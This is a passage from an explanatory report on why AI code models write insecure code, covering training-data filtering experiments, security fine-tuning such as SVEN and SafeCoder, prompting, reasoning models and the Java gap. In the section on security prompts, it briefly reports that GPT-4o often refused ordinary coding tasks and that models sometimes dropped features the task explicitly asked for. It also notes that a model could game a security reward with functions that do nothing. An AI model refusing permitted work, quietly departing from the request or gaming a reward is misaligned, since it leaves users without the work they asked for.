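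Models also learn from related languages. Yang and colleagues trained one model on the same 64 billion tokens of Java twice, and another on those tokens once plus 64 billion tokens of C#. The second model's loss on Java was about 20% lower. How well a model writes a language therefore depends on more than that language's share of the training data.

A model can be good at predicting a language and still write insecure code in it. In Yang and colleagues' results, $L_\infty$ was lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust, and highest for Python. Java is therefore one of the easiest languages to predict and Python the hardest, but models' Python code was far more secure than their Java code in Veracode's tests.

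The amount of public code in a language doesn't predict security either. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) gives the share of secure programs by language for five code models. The table compares its averages with those of the four-language study by Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues. The amounts of code are from The Stack v2 after filtering, but before BigCode limited the amount of Java and JavaScript. They are only a rough measure of how much public code exists, since the tested models had other training data.

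| Language | Public code (GB) | Secure, *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* | No weakness found, Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 480 | 69% | 24% |
| JavaScript | 277 | 65% | 13% |
| Python | 191 | 85% | 32% |
| Go | 26 | – | 51% |
| Rust | 12 | slightly below Python | – |

In this table, the languages with less code look safer. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues suggest that this may explain Go's good result, since a model trained on less Go sees fewer insecure examples. But it also sees fewer secure ones, and if the proportion of insecure examples were the same, the model would learn the same habit from fewer cases. Go could benefit only if a smaller proportion of its code were insecure, which they did not measure. Other benchmarks contradict the pattern. On CWEval, Go did worse than Python and JavaScript, and on BaxBench the Rust framework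 was among the weakest.

The mathematics of pre-training explains why more data alone doesn't make a model safer. Return to the two-way choice, and suppose that a share $p$ of the examples are insecure while the model gives the insecure option the probability $q$. Its average loss on this choice is

$$-p \log q - (1-p) \log(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. If 60% of the examples are insecure, the best possible prediction is therefore 60%. With more examples of the same kind, the model's estimate gets closer to 60%, not to zero. A model with very little data might guess 50% and so write safer code than a better-trained one.

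Security also has little influence on the total loss. *Beyond Passing Tests* notes that secure and insecure programs often differ in only a few tokens. If 4 of the 200 tokens in a function determine whether it is secure, the other 196 will usually account for most of the loss, so a model can become much better at predicting code without getting any better at predicting those 4.

More data can still help indirectly, because a small corpus may not contain enough examples of a rare safe function for the model to learn it. A shortage of examples may be one reason why fewer than a quarter of the Rust programs in Elsayed and colleagues' cryptography tests compiled. But a model that has learned both the safe and the unsafe version will still tend to write the more common one, unless the prompt or later training changes that tendency. Adding code to the corpus changes it only if the new code contains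 a different proportion of safe examples.

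## Does cleaner training data produce safer code?

Filtering insecure code out of the training data probably makes a model's output safer, but the evidence is limited. In the largest controlled experiment, a filter led to a 69% drop in the problems that an analyser found in the model's output. Most of those problems were about style and good practice, though, and security problems fell by only about 45%. The experiment covered only fine-tuning on Python. There seems to be no published test of a security filter for pre-training, where a model sees most of its code.

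### Why a match between corpus and output isn't proof

As with the path traversal mistake in Node.js servers, a match between public code and a model's output doesn't prove that the model copied anything. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* found that code smells (signs of poor design, such as very long functions) in generated code correlate highly with those in human code, and suggests that the generated smells come from the training data. But a difficult task could lead both people and models to write long, tangled code.

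Comparing models doesn't answer the question either. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) tested eight models and found more vulnerabilities in code from GPT-4o than from its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo. The newer model had different training data, but OpenAI probably changed other things too, such as the instruction tuning. The paper acknowledges that its comparison can't separate these causes.

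A controlled comparison trains the same model twice, changing only the data, and gives both versions the same prompts. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on training data and code quality and found that few studies isolate one property of the data this way. Deliberately adding insecure examples to the training data can shift a model's suggestions, which shows that data can cause insecure output, but not how much the accidental mistakes in public code contribute.

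Ideally, researchers would also repeat the training several times, because two runs on identical data can produce slightly different models. They would train another version with the same number of functions removed at random, to check that the effect came from removing insecure functions and not just from having less data.

### An experiment with 4.4 million Python functions

Improta and colleagues came closest to this design. They fine-tuned a small version of DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion parameters, to write a Python function from its description and first line. They trained one copy on all the functions from The Stack that they had checked with Semgrep. They trained the other on the 4,156,154 functions left after removing those Semgrep flagged and another 37,253 with syntax errors. Each copy was trained for one pass over its data, with the same settings.

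The two copies and the original model then each wrote the same 551,641 functions, and Semgrep checked the results. The security figures in the last row are calculated from the totals and the percentages that Improta and colleagues give for each type of problem.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on filtered functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flagged problem | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
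| Functions with a syntax error | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval tasks solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |
| Flagged problems in total | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Flagged security problems | about 5,100 | about 5,000 | about 2,800 |

The filter did not noticeably harm the model's ability to write working code. HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 Python tasks with functional tests, so the difference between 51% and 50% is one or two tasks and is not statistically significant (p = 0.688). Both fine-tuned copies did significantly better than the original model (p = 0.029).

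The difference in flagged functions is highly significant (p < 0.001). Improta and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at prompts where Semgrep flagged one copy's function but not the other's. Call the number of prompts where it flagged only the unfiltered copy's function $b$, and the number where it flagged only the filtered copy's function $c$. If the filter had no effect, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. Instead, the odds ratio $b/c$ was 6.37. The rates in the table also give the difference between them:

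$$b - c = 551{,}641 \times (0.0585 - 0.0216) \approx 20{,}400.$$

So $b$ is about 24,100 and $c$ is about 3,800. The odds ratio is about six, but the unfiltered copy wrote flagged functions 2.7 times as often as the filtered copy (5.85% against 2.16%).

The test rules out luck in the choice of prompts, but not luck in the training, because each dataset had only one training run. The copies compared also differed slightly in how much training they had. Improta and colleagues saved each copy at five points and kept the version that best predicted code outside the training set. The unfiltered version they kept had trained on about 3.5 million functions, and the filtered version, which was the last one saved, had trained on nearly 4.2 million. This difference probably matters little, since both copies had almost stopped improving by then.

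### How much of the improvement was about security?

The filtered copy's output contained 50,785 fewer flagged problems, but only about 2,300 of these, less than 5%, were security problems. About two thirds were maintainability problems, such as missing parentheses.

The unfiltered copy's output had 0.91 security problems per hundred functions, and the filtered copy's had 0.50. Security problems still rose from 6.87% to 12.29% of all flagged problems, because the other problems fell faster. The original model had 0.93 per hundred functions, so fine-tuning on unfiltered code hardly changed security. Improta and colleagues did not run a separate significance test for security, but with over half a million functions, a fall of this size is very unlikely to come from the choice of prompts.

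Even some of the security problems may be harmless. In one example, the description asks for a hashed column based on the number of a vehicle listing. The two copies calculate the hash differently:

```python
hashlib.md5(str(listing_id).encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()     # trained on all functions
hashlib.sha256(str(listing_id).encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()  # trained on filtered functions
```

Semgrep flags the first line because attackers can construct two inputs with the same MD5 hash. That would be serious for a digital signature, but it may not matter if the program only needs a label for a table row.

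### Five prompts and one useful comparison

Xia and Alalfi ran a much smaller experiment with CodeT5, an older model. They trained one copy on all of their CodeSearchNet functions and another on the 106,846 that Bandit had not flagged. They gave both copies the same five prompts, each about a task with a well-known security risk. They ran each prompt three times, but the answers never varied, so there are only five distinct answers per copy. They judged these both by hand and with Bandit.

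| Task | Trained on all functions | Trained on filtered functions |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a string | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
| Look up a user in an SQL database | Fixable, insecure | Fixable, secure |
| Run a shell command | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
| Evaluate an expression | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
| Load data from a file | Works, secure | Works, secure |

In three of the five tasks, neither copy produced code whose security could be judged. For the encryption task, both checked the function's arguments dozens of times and never encrypted anything.

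Only the database task shows a difference. The unfiltered copy inserted the username into the command as text, while the filtered copy used placeholders. "Fixable" is still a generous description of the filtered copy's function, which keeps repeating the condition `username = ?` and reports that the user exists whenever the query runs without an error, even if it finds nobody.

According to the paper's abstract, the filtered copy produced "fewer security issues" while its code was about as correct. The only insecure answer from either copy came from the unfiltered one. If the filter had no effect and the copies happened to differ on one task, the filtered copy would have fewer insecure answers half the time. The claim about correctness is also weak, because both copies failed so often that a moderate loss of correctness would be hard to notice. Xia and Alalfi are more careful in the body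 of the paper, where they call their evidence weak.

### Other models and Java

*Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) supports the idea that cleaner training data produces cleaner code, although it measured code smells and not security. The study fine-tuned two DeepSeek models and Qwen-Coder on either an original dataset or a version cleaned of code smells. The models trained on the cleaned version produced 61.0%, 79.6% and 83.1% fewer smells than the same models trained on the original. The reductions were slightly smaller when compared with the models before any fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on the original data had increased smells by about 5% in one model and 22% in the other two.

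Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the main test outside Python, reported in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for the Security of Code*. They took 200,000 examples of Java code with descriptions and removed the 12,847 (6.4%) that the analysers SpotBugs and PMD flagged. They then fine-tuned CodeLlama 7B on the rest, using several methods that train only a small number of additional parameters. The most successful was prompt-tuning, which places a few trained vectors in front of each prompt and leaves the model unchanged.

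A third analyser, CodeQL, checked the output. Of the Java programs that compiled, it passed 73.9% before the training and 78.7% after prompt-tuning. The same model improved much more in Python, from 66.2% to 82.3%. The Python prompts targeted known weaknesses, while the Java prompts covered more general tasks, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Java is harder to improve.

Lee and colleagues compared the trained model only with the untrained one, not with a model trained on unfiltered Java, so they can't tell whether the improvement came from clean code or just from more Java code. In Improta and colleagues' experiment, even fine-tuning on unfiltered code reduced the share of flagged functions, from 7.09% to 5.85%.

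The study is also one of the few to report figures on insecure code in two languages. Lee and colleagues found problems in 6.4% of the Java examples and about 17% of the Python files they collected. The lower Java figure doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that Java has worse training data, because they used a different analyser for each language and the Python examples were whole files, which have more room for mistakes.

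In the Python tests, the benefit of clean data depended on the temperature. Lee and colleagues measured the share of all samples that both compiled and passed the security check. At temperature 1, prompt-tuning on clean code raised this share for all eight models. At temperature 0, it raised the share for one model, left it unchanged for another and lowered it for the other six. A small shift in a model's probabilities can easily have no effect at temperature 0, but that doesn't explain why the share fell for most models.

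These figures warrant some caution because two rates that should be equal differ. For prompt-tuned CodeGen2 16B, the rates at the six temperatures average 71.4%, but the paper reports a combined rate of 80.9% for the same number of samples.

### Filtering and judging with the same tool

Improta and colleagues used Semgrep both to filter the training data and to judge the output. A model trained this way might learn to avoid the mistakes Semgrep can detect and keep making those it can't.

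Suppose that 100 functions in the training data query a database, 60 of them insecurely. An analyser with a recall of 50% and no false alarms flags 30 of the 60. Removing those leaves 70 functions, of which 30 are still insecure. In general, if $p$ is the insecure share and $r$ the analyser's recall, the share after filtering is

$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.3} \approx 0.43.$$

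A model that reproduces these proportions would write insecure queries 43% of the time instead of 60%. The same analyser can't detect any of the remaining mistakes, so the rate it measures would fall from 30% to zero, greatly overstating how much the filter helped.

At low temperatures, the real improvement could be larger than this. If the model chooses between one safe and one insecure form, a filter that catches half of the insecure code would lower the insecure share from 60% to 43%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.2 would then produce the insecure form about 19% of the time instead of 88%, because low temperatures favor the more likely form, and the filter has made that the safe one.

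Improta and colleagues checked 400 of Semgrep's findings by hand and confirmed 97.75% of them, so the problems that disappeared were mostly real, at least by Semgrep's rules. But the check measured only false alarms, not the problems that Semgrep missed. Most of the findings in the data were also not about security.

Lee and colleagues' Java test avoids the problem by using different analysers for filtering and judging, but it has no unfiltered control. Xia and Alalfi included a control and judged the output by hand, but made only one useful comparison. Improta and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers could check the output of both copies with CodeQL or write security tests for some of the functions.

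### From fine-tuning to pre-training

Fine-tuning experiments may be weak evidence about pre-training because the model has already trained on a huge amount of code. DeepSeek-Coder had trained on 2 trillion tokens before Improta and colleagues fine-tuned it on 4.4 million functions. They limited each example to 1,024 tokens, so the fine-tuning data contained at most 4.5 billion tokens, less than 0.25% of the earlier total.

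Still, this small amount of clean code nearly halved the number of flagged security problems. Semgrep still found about 2,800 problems in the output, even though it had flagged none of the functions in the filtered data. The model must have learned those patterns earlier or produced them by combining harmless ones. If most came from pre-training, filtering at that stage could prevent more problems than filtering at the end of training.

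Results from small experiments don't always carry over to longer training. He and colleagues describe a study in which removing long files from the training data improved results on short tasks when computing power was limited, but the advantage disappeared with more training. Pre-training data also includes tutorials, forum posts and code in related languages, so a model could learn to write insecure code from material that a code filter doesn't cover.

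The right experiment would pre-train two models from scratch, one without the insecure code. In a similar experiment on correctness, described by He and colleagues, researchers removed code that didn't compile and kept the model, the total number of tokens, the remaining data and the training settings the same. The model trained on the filtered data wrote correct code more often. A security version could start with small models and include several languages, which would show whether a filter helps Java more than Python.

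Commercial laboratories may already filter for security without publishing the results. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, describes several possible methods, such as rules that search for unsafe functions, trained classifiers and manual review of a small sample, but gives no controlled results for them. According to the survey, no widely used standard requires dataset creators to report how much insecure code their data contains. In May 2026, Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues still presented filtering with static analysis as an option for model developers to consider.

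Quality filters can also make a model worse. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, the developers of OpenCoder tried keeping only code from GitHub projects with many stars, and the model got worse because the code was less varied. A security filter carries a similar risk. If most public examples of some task are insecure, deleting them leaves the model few examples of that task.

Rewriting insecure code would avoid this loss. In the database example, repairing the 30 flagged functions would keep all 100 examples and lower the insecure share to 30%, while deleting them would leave it at 43%. *Beyond Passing Tests* also describes SwallowCode, a dataset that combines an analyser with a language model that rewrites code, but the purpose is to make the style consistent. A filter that rewrites code for security would have to ensure the repaired functions still work.

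### Do models need to see insecure code?

Lee and colleagues' study offers some evidence against the concern that removing all insecure code from training data might prevent a model from learning what to avoid. The study includes prefix-tuning, which adds trained vectors at every layer of the model, and SVEN, which builds on prefix-tuning by rewarding secure code and penalising insecure code. Comparing the two shows roughly what the rewards and penalties add.

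In six of the eight models, plain prefix-tuning on clean code produced a higher share of programs that compiled and passed the security check than SVEN did, by 0.2 to 6.8 percentage points. SVEN was ahead in the other two, by about 2 points each. However, Lee and colleagues write that every method used the same dataset, which was supposed to contain only secure code, so it is unclear which insecure examples SVEN could have learned from.

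All eight models had also seen insecure code in pre-training, so the comparison shows that fine-tuning can work without more insecure examples, but not that a model could be trained without any.

Writing secure code and recognising insecure code are also different skills. A model that reviews programs has to recognise flaws such as SQL injection, and none of these experiments measured whether filtering weakens that ability. Developers could instead keep the insecure code and label it, so that the model can learn from it without learning to produce it by default.

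## Can later training, reasoning or instructions override the corpus?

Later training can override much of what a model learned from its corpus, but mainly for the weaknesses that training covers. In one experiment with six models, training on fewer than 1,300 security examples raised the average share of secure programs from 65% to 91%. It did little for weaknesses missing from the examples. Asking for secure code in the prompt usually helps less, and the evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed.

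How much the corpus matters depends on why a model writes insecure code. If the model never learned the safe version, someone has to supply examples of it. If it learned both versions and only writes the insecure one by default, a small intervention may be enough to make it write the safe one.

### Do models know the safe version?

Blain and Noiseux chose 89 programs, written by five models, in which their analyser had proved a vulnerability. They asked the model that wrote each program to review it for security flaws. The models identified 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable, so they often seemed able to recognise flaws in code they had written.

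However, the test included no safe programs, so it can't measure how often the models raise false alarms. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its programs, but a model that calls every program vulnerable would do the same. Spotting a flaw is also easier than writing the correct version.

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) provides better evidence. It introduces SVEN, which steers a model with prefix-tuning. SVEN leaves the model itself unchanged and trains two prefixes (sets of added vectors), one for secure code and one for insecure code. The training data is 803 pairs of functions in Python, C and C++, each showing the code before and after someone fixed a vulnerability. For the 2.7-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the insecure prefix lowered it to 36.8%.

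In one of the tasks, the program has to read a file from a safe folder. Without a prefix, the model often just joined the folder and the requested path, the same mistake as in the Node.js servers. With the secure prefix, it almost always called `safe_join`, a function that refuses paths outside the folder. The prefix is only about 0.1% of the model's size, so most of what the model knew about such functions probably came from pre-training. (But 0.1% of 2.7 billion is still 2.7 million numbers, which is enough to store a few fixes.)

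A comment saying that the following code is secure had no such effect. CodeGen wasn't trained to follow instructions, so comments or requests may still help with newer models.

### Training on pairs of insecure and fixed code

SafeCoder, SVEN's successor, adds security to instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to respond to requests. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, collected most of their examples automatically:

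1. They searched 145 million GitHub commits for small changes with security keywords in the message, which left about 150,000.
2. They ran CodeQL on the code before and after each change. It could analyse about 25,000 of the projects, and in 1,211 cases the change had removed every finding of a particular weakness.
3. GPT-4 wrote a short request that fitted both versions of the code and didn't mention security.
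4. They removed surplus examples of the most common weaknesses, which left 465 examples in six languages, and added SVEN's 803 pairs.

One example is a request for a Python function that generates an RSA encryption key. The secure version makes a 2,048-bit key, and the insecure version differs only in making a 1,024-bit key, which is too short.

The training compares the two versions and ignores every token they share. If $s_t$ are the tokens of the secure version and $v_t$ those of the insecure one, the loss is

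$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log P(s_t) \;-\; \sum_t m'_t \log\bigl(1 - P(v_t)\bigr).$$

$P$ is the probability the model assigns to a token, given the request and the code so far. The masks $m_t$ and $m'_t$ are 1 where the versions differ and 0 elsewhere. The first sum rewards high probability on the secure tokens, and the second penalises high probability on the insecure ones.

If each key length is a single token and the model gives 2,048 a probability of 15% and 1,024 a probability of 80%, the loss is $-\log 0.15 - \log 0.20 \approx 3.5$. If training changes the probabilities to 95% and 3%, the loss falls to about 0.08.

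The masks address a problem in pre-training: the few tokens that determine whether code is secure hardly affect the total loss. StarCoder-1B, a small code model, wrote secure programs 92.1% of the time after the full training, but only 79.9% of the time when He, Vero and colleagues left out the masks. It wrote secure programs 87.0% of the time when they left out the penalty for insecure tokens.

They mixed the security examples with a much larger set of ordinary requests, so that the models would keep their other abilities. Scores on HumanEval were only 0.9 to 2.7 points lower than after ordinary instruction tuning alone. But HumanEval's tasks are different from those in the security test, so these scores don't show whether the programs in that test worked. They also used CodeQL both to help choose the training examples and to judge the programs, which is the same problem as filtering and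 judging with one tool.

### Weaknesses missing from the training data

He, Vero and colleagues also tested four of the models on 15 Python tasks about weaknesses that SafeCoder's examples didn't cover, including log injection. The average share of secure programs rose only from 57.9% to 59.5%. Mistral-7B improved by almost 10 points, while StarCoder-1B got 4 points worse.

SVEN did better on new weaknesses. The secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from 53.4% to 77.1% on one set of 12 tasks, and from 49.1% to 57.3% on another set of 17. Some of the new weaknesses were closely related to those in SVEN's training data. For example, the first set included general buffer errors, and the training data included reads and writes past the end of a buffer. But the prefix also helped with unsafe deserialization, which isn't closely related to any weakness in the data.

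### Does the training carry over to other languages?

Transfer between languages is just as uneven. In a test of their training data, He, Vero and colleagues trained a version of StarCoder-1B whose only security examples were SVEN's pairs in Python, C and C++. Their detailed results show how this version did in JavaScript, Ruby, Java and Go on four weaknesses that the pairs cover. One is command injection (CWE-78), in which outside input becomes part of a system command. The table shows the share of secure programs for each task.

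| Task | No security examples | Python, C and C++ examples | All SafeCoder examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal, JavaScript | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Path traversal, Ruby | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Path traversal, Java | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Command injection, JavaScript | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Command injection, Ruby | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting, JavaScript | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting, Go | 0% | 58% | 100% |
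| Cross-site scripting, Java | 16% | 92% | 100% |
| SQL injection, Go | 81% | 100% | 5% |

All three versions scored 100% on three other tasks. Across all 12 tasks, they averaged 33%, 63% and 92%, so examples in other languages provided about half of the total improvement.

The first row is good evidence that a model can write insecure code by default even when it has learned the secure version. The model never wrote a secure JavaScript program for this task until it trained on security examples in other languages, and then it always did. It must have learned the secure JavaScript version from other data. In Java and Ruby, the same examples had no effect on path traversal, either because the model hadn't learned the secure version in those languages or because the training didn't transfer to them.

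The last row shows that security training can backfire. The model did far worse on SQL injection in Go after training on the full set, even though the set includes eight examples of that problem. Its score for hashing passwords in Python also fell, from 97% to 3%. One possible reason is that fixes often replace an outdated hash function with SHA-256, which is fine for many purposes but too fast to protect passwords well. These results come from one small model with one task per row, so they might differ on other tasks.

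### Rewarding secure code

Newer work has mostly changed the training examples. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues describe ProSec, which trains models on artificial examples built around known weaknesses and improved security by up to 25.2% over datasets such as SafeCoder's. They also mention a study in which training on real vulnerability fixes improved security by only about 6.4% in C and 5.4% in C++.

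Another option is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Veracode argues that developers mostly reward code for working, which doesn't favor secure code when the secure and insecure versions both pass the tests. Veracode doesn't know how the leading laboratories train their models, but the mathematics supports its argument.

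Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If $\pi_0$ is the probability of an answer before training, $\pi$ its probability afterwards, $r$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible result satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(\text{safe})}{\pi(\text{insecure})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{safe})}{\pi_0(\text{insecure})} \times e^{(r_{\text{safe}} - r_{\text{insecure}})/\beta}.$$

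If both versions of `find_user` get the same reward, the last factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

If the safe version earns a reward of 1, the insecure one earns 0, and $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio grows by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. A model that wrote the safe version 40% of the time would then write it 83% of the time, but one that started at 1% would reach only 7%. A weaker penalty would help, but training can reward the safe version only if the model sometimes writes it. StarCoder-1B's Java programs for path traversal were all insecure, so a model like that would first need examples of the safe version.

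The reward would also have to require working code, or the model could earn it with functions that do nothing. He, Vero and colleagues (2024) and Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues (2026) both left reinforcement learning to future work.

### Repairs work better in Python and Go

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues tried to make models write safer code in all four languages they studied. They fine-tuned four of their five models, separately for each language, on 54 secure examples. They also tested three kinds of prompt on all five models. The first contains an insecure sample and an instruction not to write code like it. The second contains a checklist of items such as validating input and preventing cross-site scripting. With the third, the model writes its own instructions for producing secure code before it writes the code.

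The first figure in each cell is the average drop in the number of weaknesses, and the second is the drop in their total severity, based on CodeQL's score for each type of weakness.

| Language | Insecure sample | Checklist | Model's own instructions | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 14% / 19% | 60% / 62% | 75% / 79% | 80% / 87% |
| Go | 35% / 34% | 50% / 42% | 62% / 59% | 87% / 88% |
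| JavaScript | −6% / 12% | 24% / 43% | 30% / 54% | 51% / 70% |
| Java | 3% / 12% | 10% / 31% | 19% / 49% | 41% / 75% |

The first figure is probably the change in the number of weaknesses, as the study describes it elsewhere. The study labels it as the change in the number of *samples* with a weakness, but that can't be right. With the insecure sample in the prompt, the figure for o4-mini's JavaScript rose by 26%. Since 89 of its 100 original samples were already insecure, that would make 112 insecure samples out of 100.

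In Java, fine-tuning cut severity much more than the number of weaknesses, because it removed serious ones and left many milder ones. It eliminated SQL injection and unsafe deserialization in all four models. Improper input validation, the most common finding in Java and JavaScript, was much harder to remove. Judging by the printed samples, the checker appears to flag some harmless code as improper validation. If so, no training can bring the count to zero without changing code that is already safe.

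The fine-tuning results are probably too optimistic, because the training examples included secure solutions to the same ten programs used for testing. The researchers therefore also tested the models on three new programs with weaknesses from the original set. Severity fell by 83% in GPT-4.1's Python code for the new programs, compared with 74% for the corresponding old ones. In DeepSeek's Java code, it fell by 61%, compared with 79%. The models had learned more than the answers to ten tasks, but this test doesn't show whether they also avoid weaknesses that the training left out.

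Some fixes also broke the code. With its own security instructions, DeepSeek's Go code passed 48% of the functional tests, down from 66.67%. GPT-5's Python pass rate fell from 96.33% to 83.33% with the checklist, while GPT-4.1's Java pass rate rose slightly.

Other fixes introduced new weaknesses. When DeepSeek followed its own security instructions, it often added log messages without cleaning the input, which made log injection the most common new weakness. Models also tried to validate input with regular expressions that an attacker could make extremely slow. Fine-tuning caused fewer such problems than any of the prompts.

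### Why do security prompts give such different results?

Other studies found that security prompts help much less. Blain and Noiseux repeated 50 of their tasks with an instruction to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow. Across five models, the average share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, a drop of ten programs out of 250. Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't change and Llama 3.3 got slightly worse.

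He, Vero and colleagues got a similar result with four older models. A general request for secure code raised the average share of secure programs from 60.4% to 63.4%. Naming and describing the exact weakness raised it to 65.7%, but a developer would rarely know in advance which weakness to name.

The results differ partly because the studies count different things. If a program has three weaknesses and a better prompt removes two, the number of weaknesses falls by 67%, but the program is still insecure. Blain and Noiseux counted vulnerable programs, so they would record no improvement.

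The effect of an instruction also depends on the type of weakness. In Blain and Noiseux's test, the instruction helped a little with passwords and cryptography but made almost no difference to memory allocation, where the models kept leaving out the overflow check they were asked to include. This suggests that a habit can persist despite a direct request, as path traversal did in the chatbots' Node.js servers.

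Telling a model which safe function to use doesn't always help either. In a small test, Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues added such advice to the prompts for three tasks in Python and Java. Total severity fell by 70–73% in Python, depending on the model, but in Java the change ranged from a 37% fall to a 12% rise. A model that is told which function to use can still use it wrongly or make another mistake in the surrounding code.

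A prompt can also change which weaknesses appear without making them rarer overall. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues, 2026) tested five prompts on 424 Python tasks with GPT-4o and a small Llama model. As the prompts became stricter, GPT-4o's high-severity findings fell from 20.8% to 13.6%, but its low-severity findings rose from 32% to 43.5%.

This shift may still be an improvement, because a real fix can turn a high-severity warning into a low-severity one. For example, Bandit, one of the two analysers in the study, can give a high-severity warning when a program passes outside input to a system shell. If the program runs the same command without a shell, which is safer, Bandit still gives a low-severity warning.

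Two other effects make the comparison difficult. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o produced no valid code for 338 of the 424 tasks, often because it refused. The more structured prompts reduced this to between 37 and 52 tasks, so they also changed which programs the analysers could check. Under the stricter prompts, the models sometimes removed or replaced an unsafe feature that the task had explicitly asked for, which an analyser would count as a success but the user might not.

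### Does reasoning make code safer?

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice mistakes. In October 2025, Veracode reported pass rates of 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5, but 52% for GPT-5-chat, the version without reasoning. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat is 18 points, or about 14 of the 80 tasks. Veracode suggests that reasoning works like an internal code review.

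Other results in the same list fit this explanation less well. The reasoning models o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 59%, the same as GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason. o4-mini also scored 59% when set to reason for longer, and xAI's Grok 4 scored only 55%.

Newer models didn't consistently repeat GPT-5's success. In spring 2026, Veracode found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did about as well as GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 stayed between 55% and 60%, and Claude 4.5 and 4.6 did no better than earlier Claude models. Users can choose how much GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 reason, and Veracode doesn't give the setting it used, so the two models may have reasoned less than GPT-5 did. Claude Opus 5.5 later scored high too, so high scores were no longer limited to OpenAI's models.

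Comparing models from different companies can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in their training data, size and later training. Even GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat may differ in more than reasoning. Veracode suggests that OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 on security tasks, since it reports results from hacking competitions, or on examples of good reasoning about security, and that either could explain the model's results. A better test would give one model the same tasks several times with reasoning on and off. The two o4-mini results come closest, and they show no benefit from longer reasoning.

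The effect may also depend on the language. In the four-language study, the three models with reasoning abilities (o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5) can be compared with the two others, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These are the average shares of insecure samples before any attempt at repair:

| Language | Models without reasoning | Models with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 79% | 60% |
| Java | 82% | 72% |
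| Go | 54% | 45% |
| JavaScript | 87% | 88% |

The reasoning models did much better in Python, somewhat better in Java and Go, and no better in JavaScript. With only five models from three companies, other differences in training could explain the whole pattern. But if reasoning helps, it seems to help more in Python than in Java, so it could widen the gap between them.

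## Why does Java score so low?

Nobody has established why models score only about half as well in Java as in C# on Veracode's tests. Java's libraries probably account for part of the gap, since they make some insecure code easier to write than C#'s libraries do. The libraries don't explain the poor results on SQL injection, where both languages offer nearly the same secure and insecure options. Old Java code in the training data and the way Veracode wrote its tasks are likelier causes of those results. Veracode's analyser may also wrongly flag Java code more often than C# code, but it would have to be wrong very often to produce the whole gap.

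Each of these four explanations makes a prediction that researchers could check.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Legacy code | Models write old-fashioned Java even where a safer form has existed for years, and a model trained only on recent Java does better |
| Java's libraries | Java trails C# only on tasks where Java's insecure form is shorter or is the default |
| The checker | Real attacks succeed about equally often against Java and the other languages |
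| The tasks | The gap shrinks when every language gets the same tasks |

### Old Java code

Veracode proposed the legacy-code explanation in its first report, in July 2025. It suggested that Java training data contains more examples of vulnerable code because Java has a long history on servers and "predates the recognition of SQL injection as a vulnerability". By spring 2026, Veracode had reworded this, suggesting that models are "over-trained on legacy Java patterns" from before modern security frameworks.

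Python (1991), Java (1995) and JavaScript (1995) all appeared before the first public description of SQL injection in 1998, so the dates alone don't set Java apart. The argument works only if it is about how the languages were used. Many companies built database-backed websites in Java in the late 1990s, while JavaScript ran mostly in browsers until Node.js appeared in 2009. But Java has had parameterised queries, the safe way to query a database, since 1997.

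This explanation holds only if much of the public Java code is old, the old code is less secure than the new, and models reproduce it. There is some evidence that much of the code is old and that models reproduce old code, but apparently none that the old code is less secure.

Plenty of public Java code still targets old versions of the language. *MigrationBench* (Liu, 2025) contains 5,102 repositories for testing whether models can move programs from Java 8, released in 2014, to Java 17 or 21. It includes only Java 8 projects, so it doesn't show what share of all Java code they make up. A project can also use Java 8 and still be secure.

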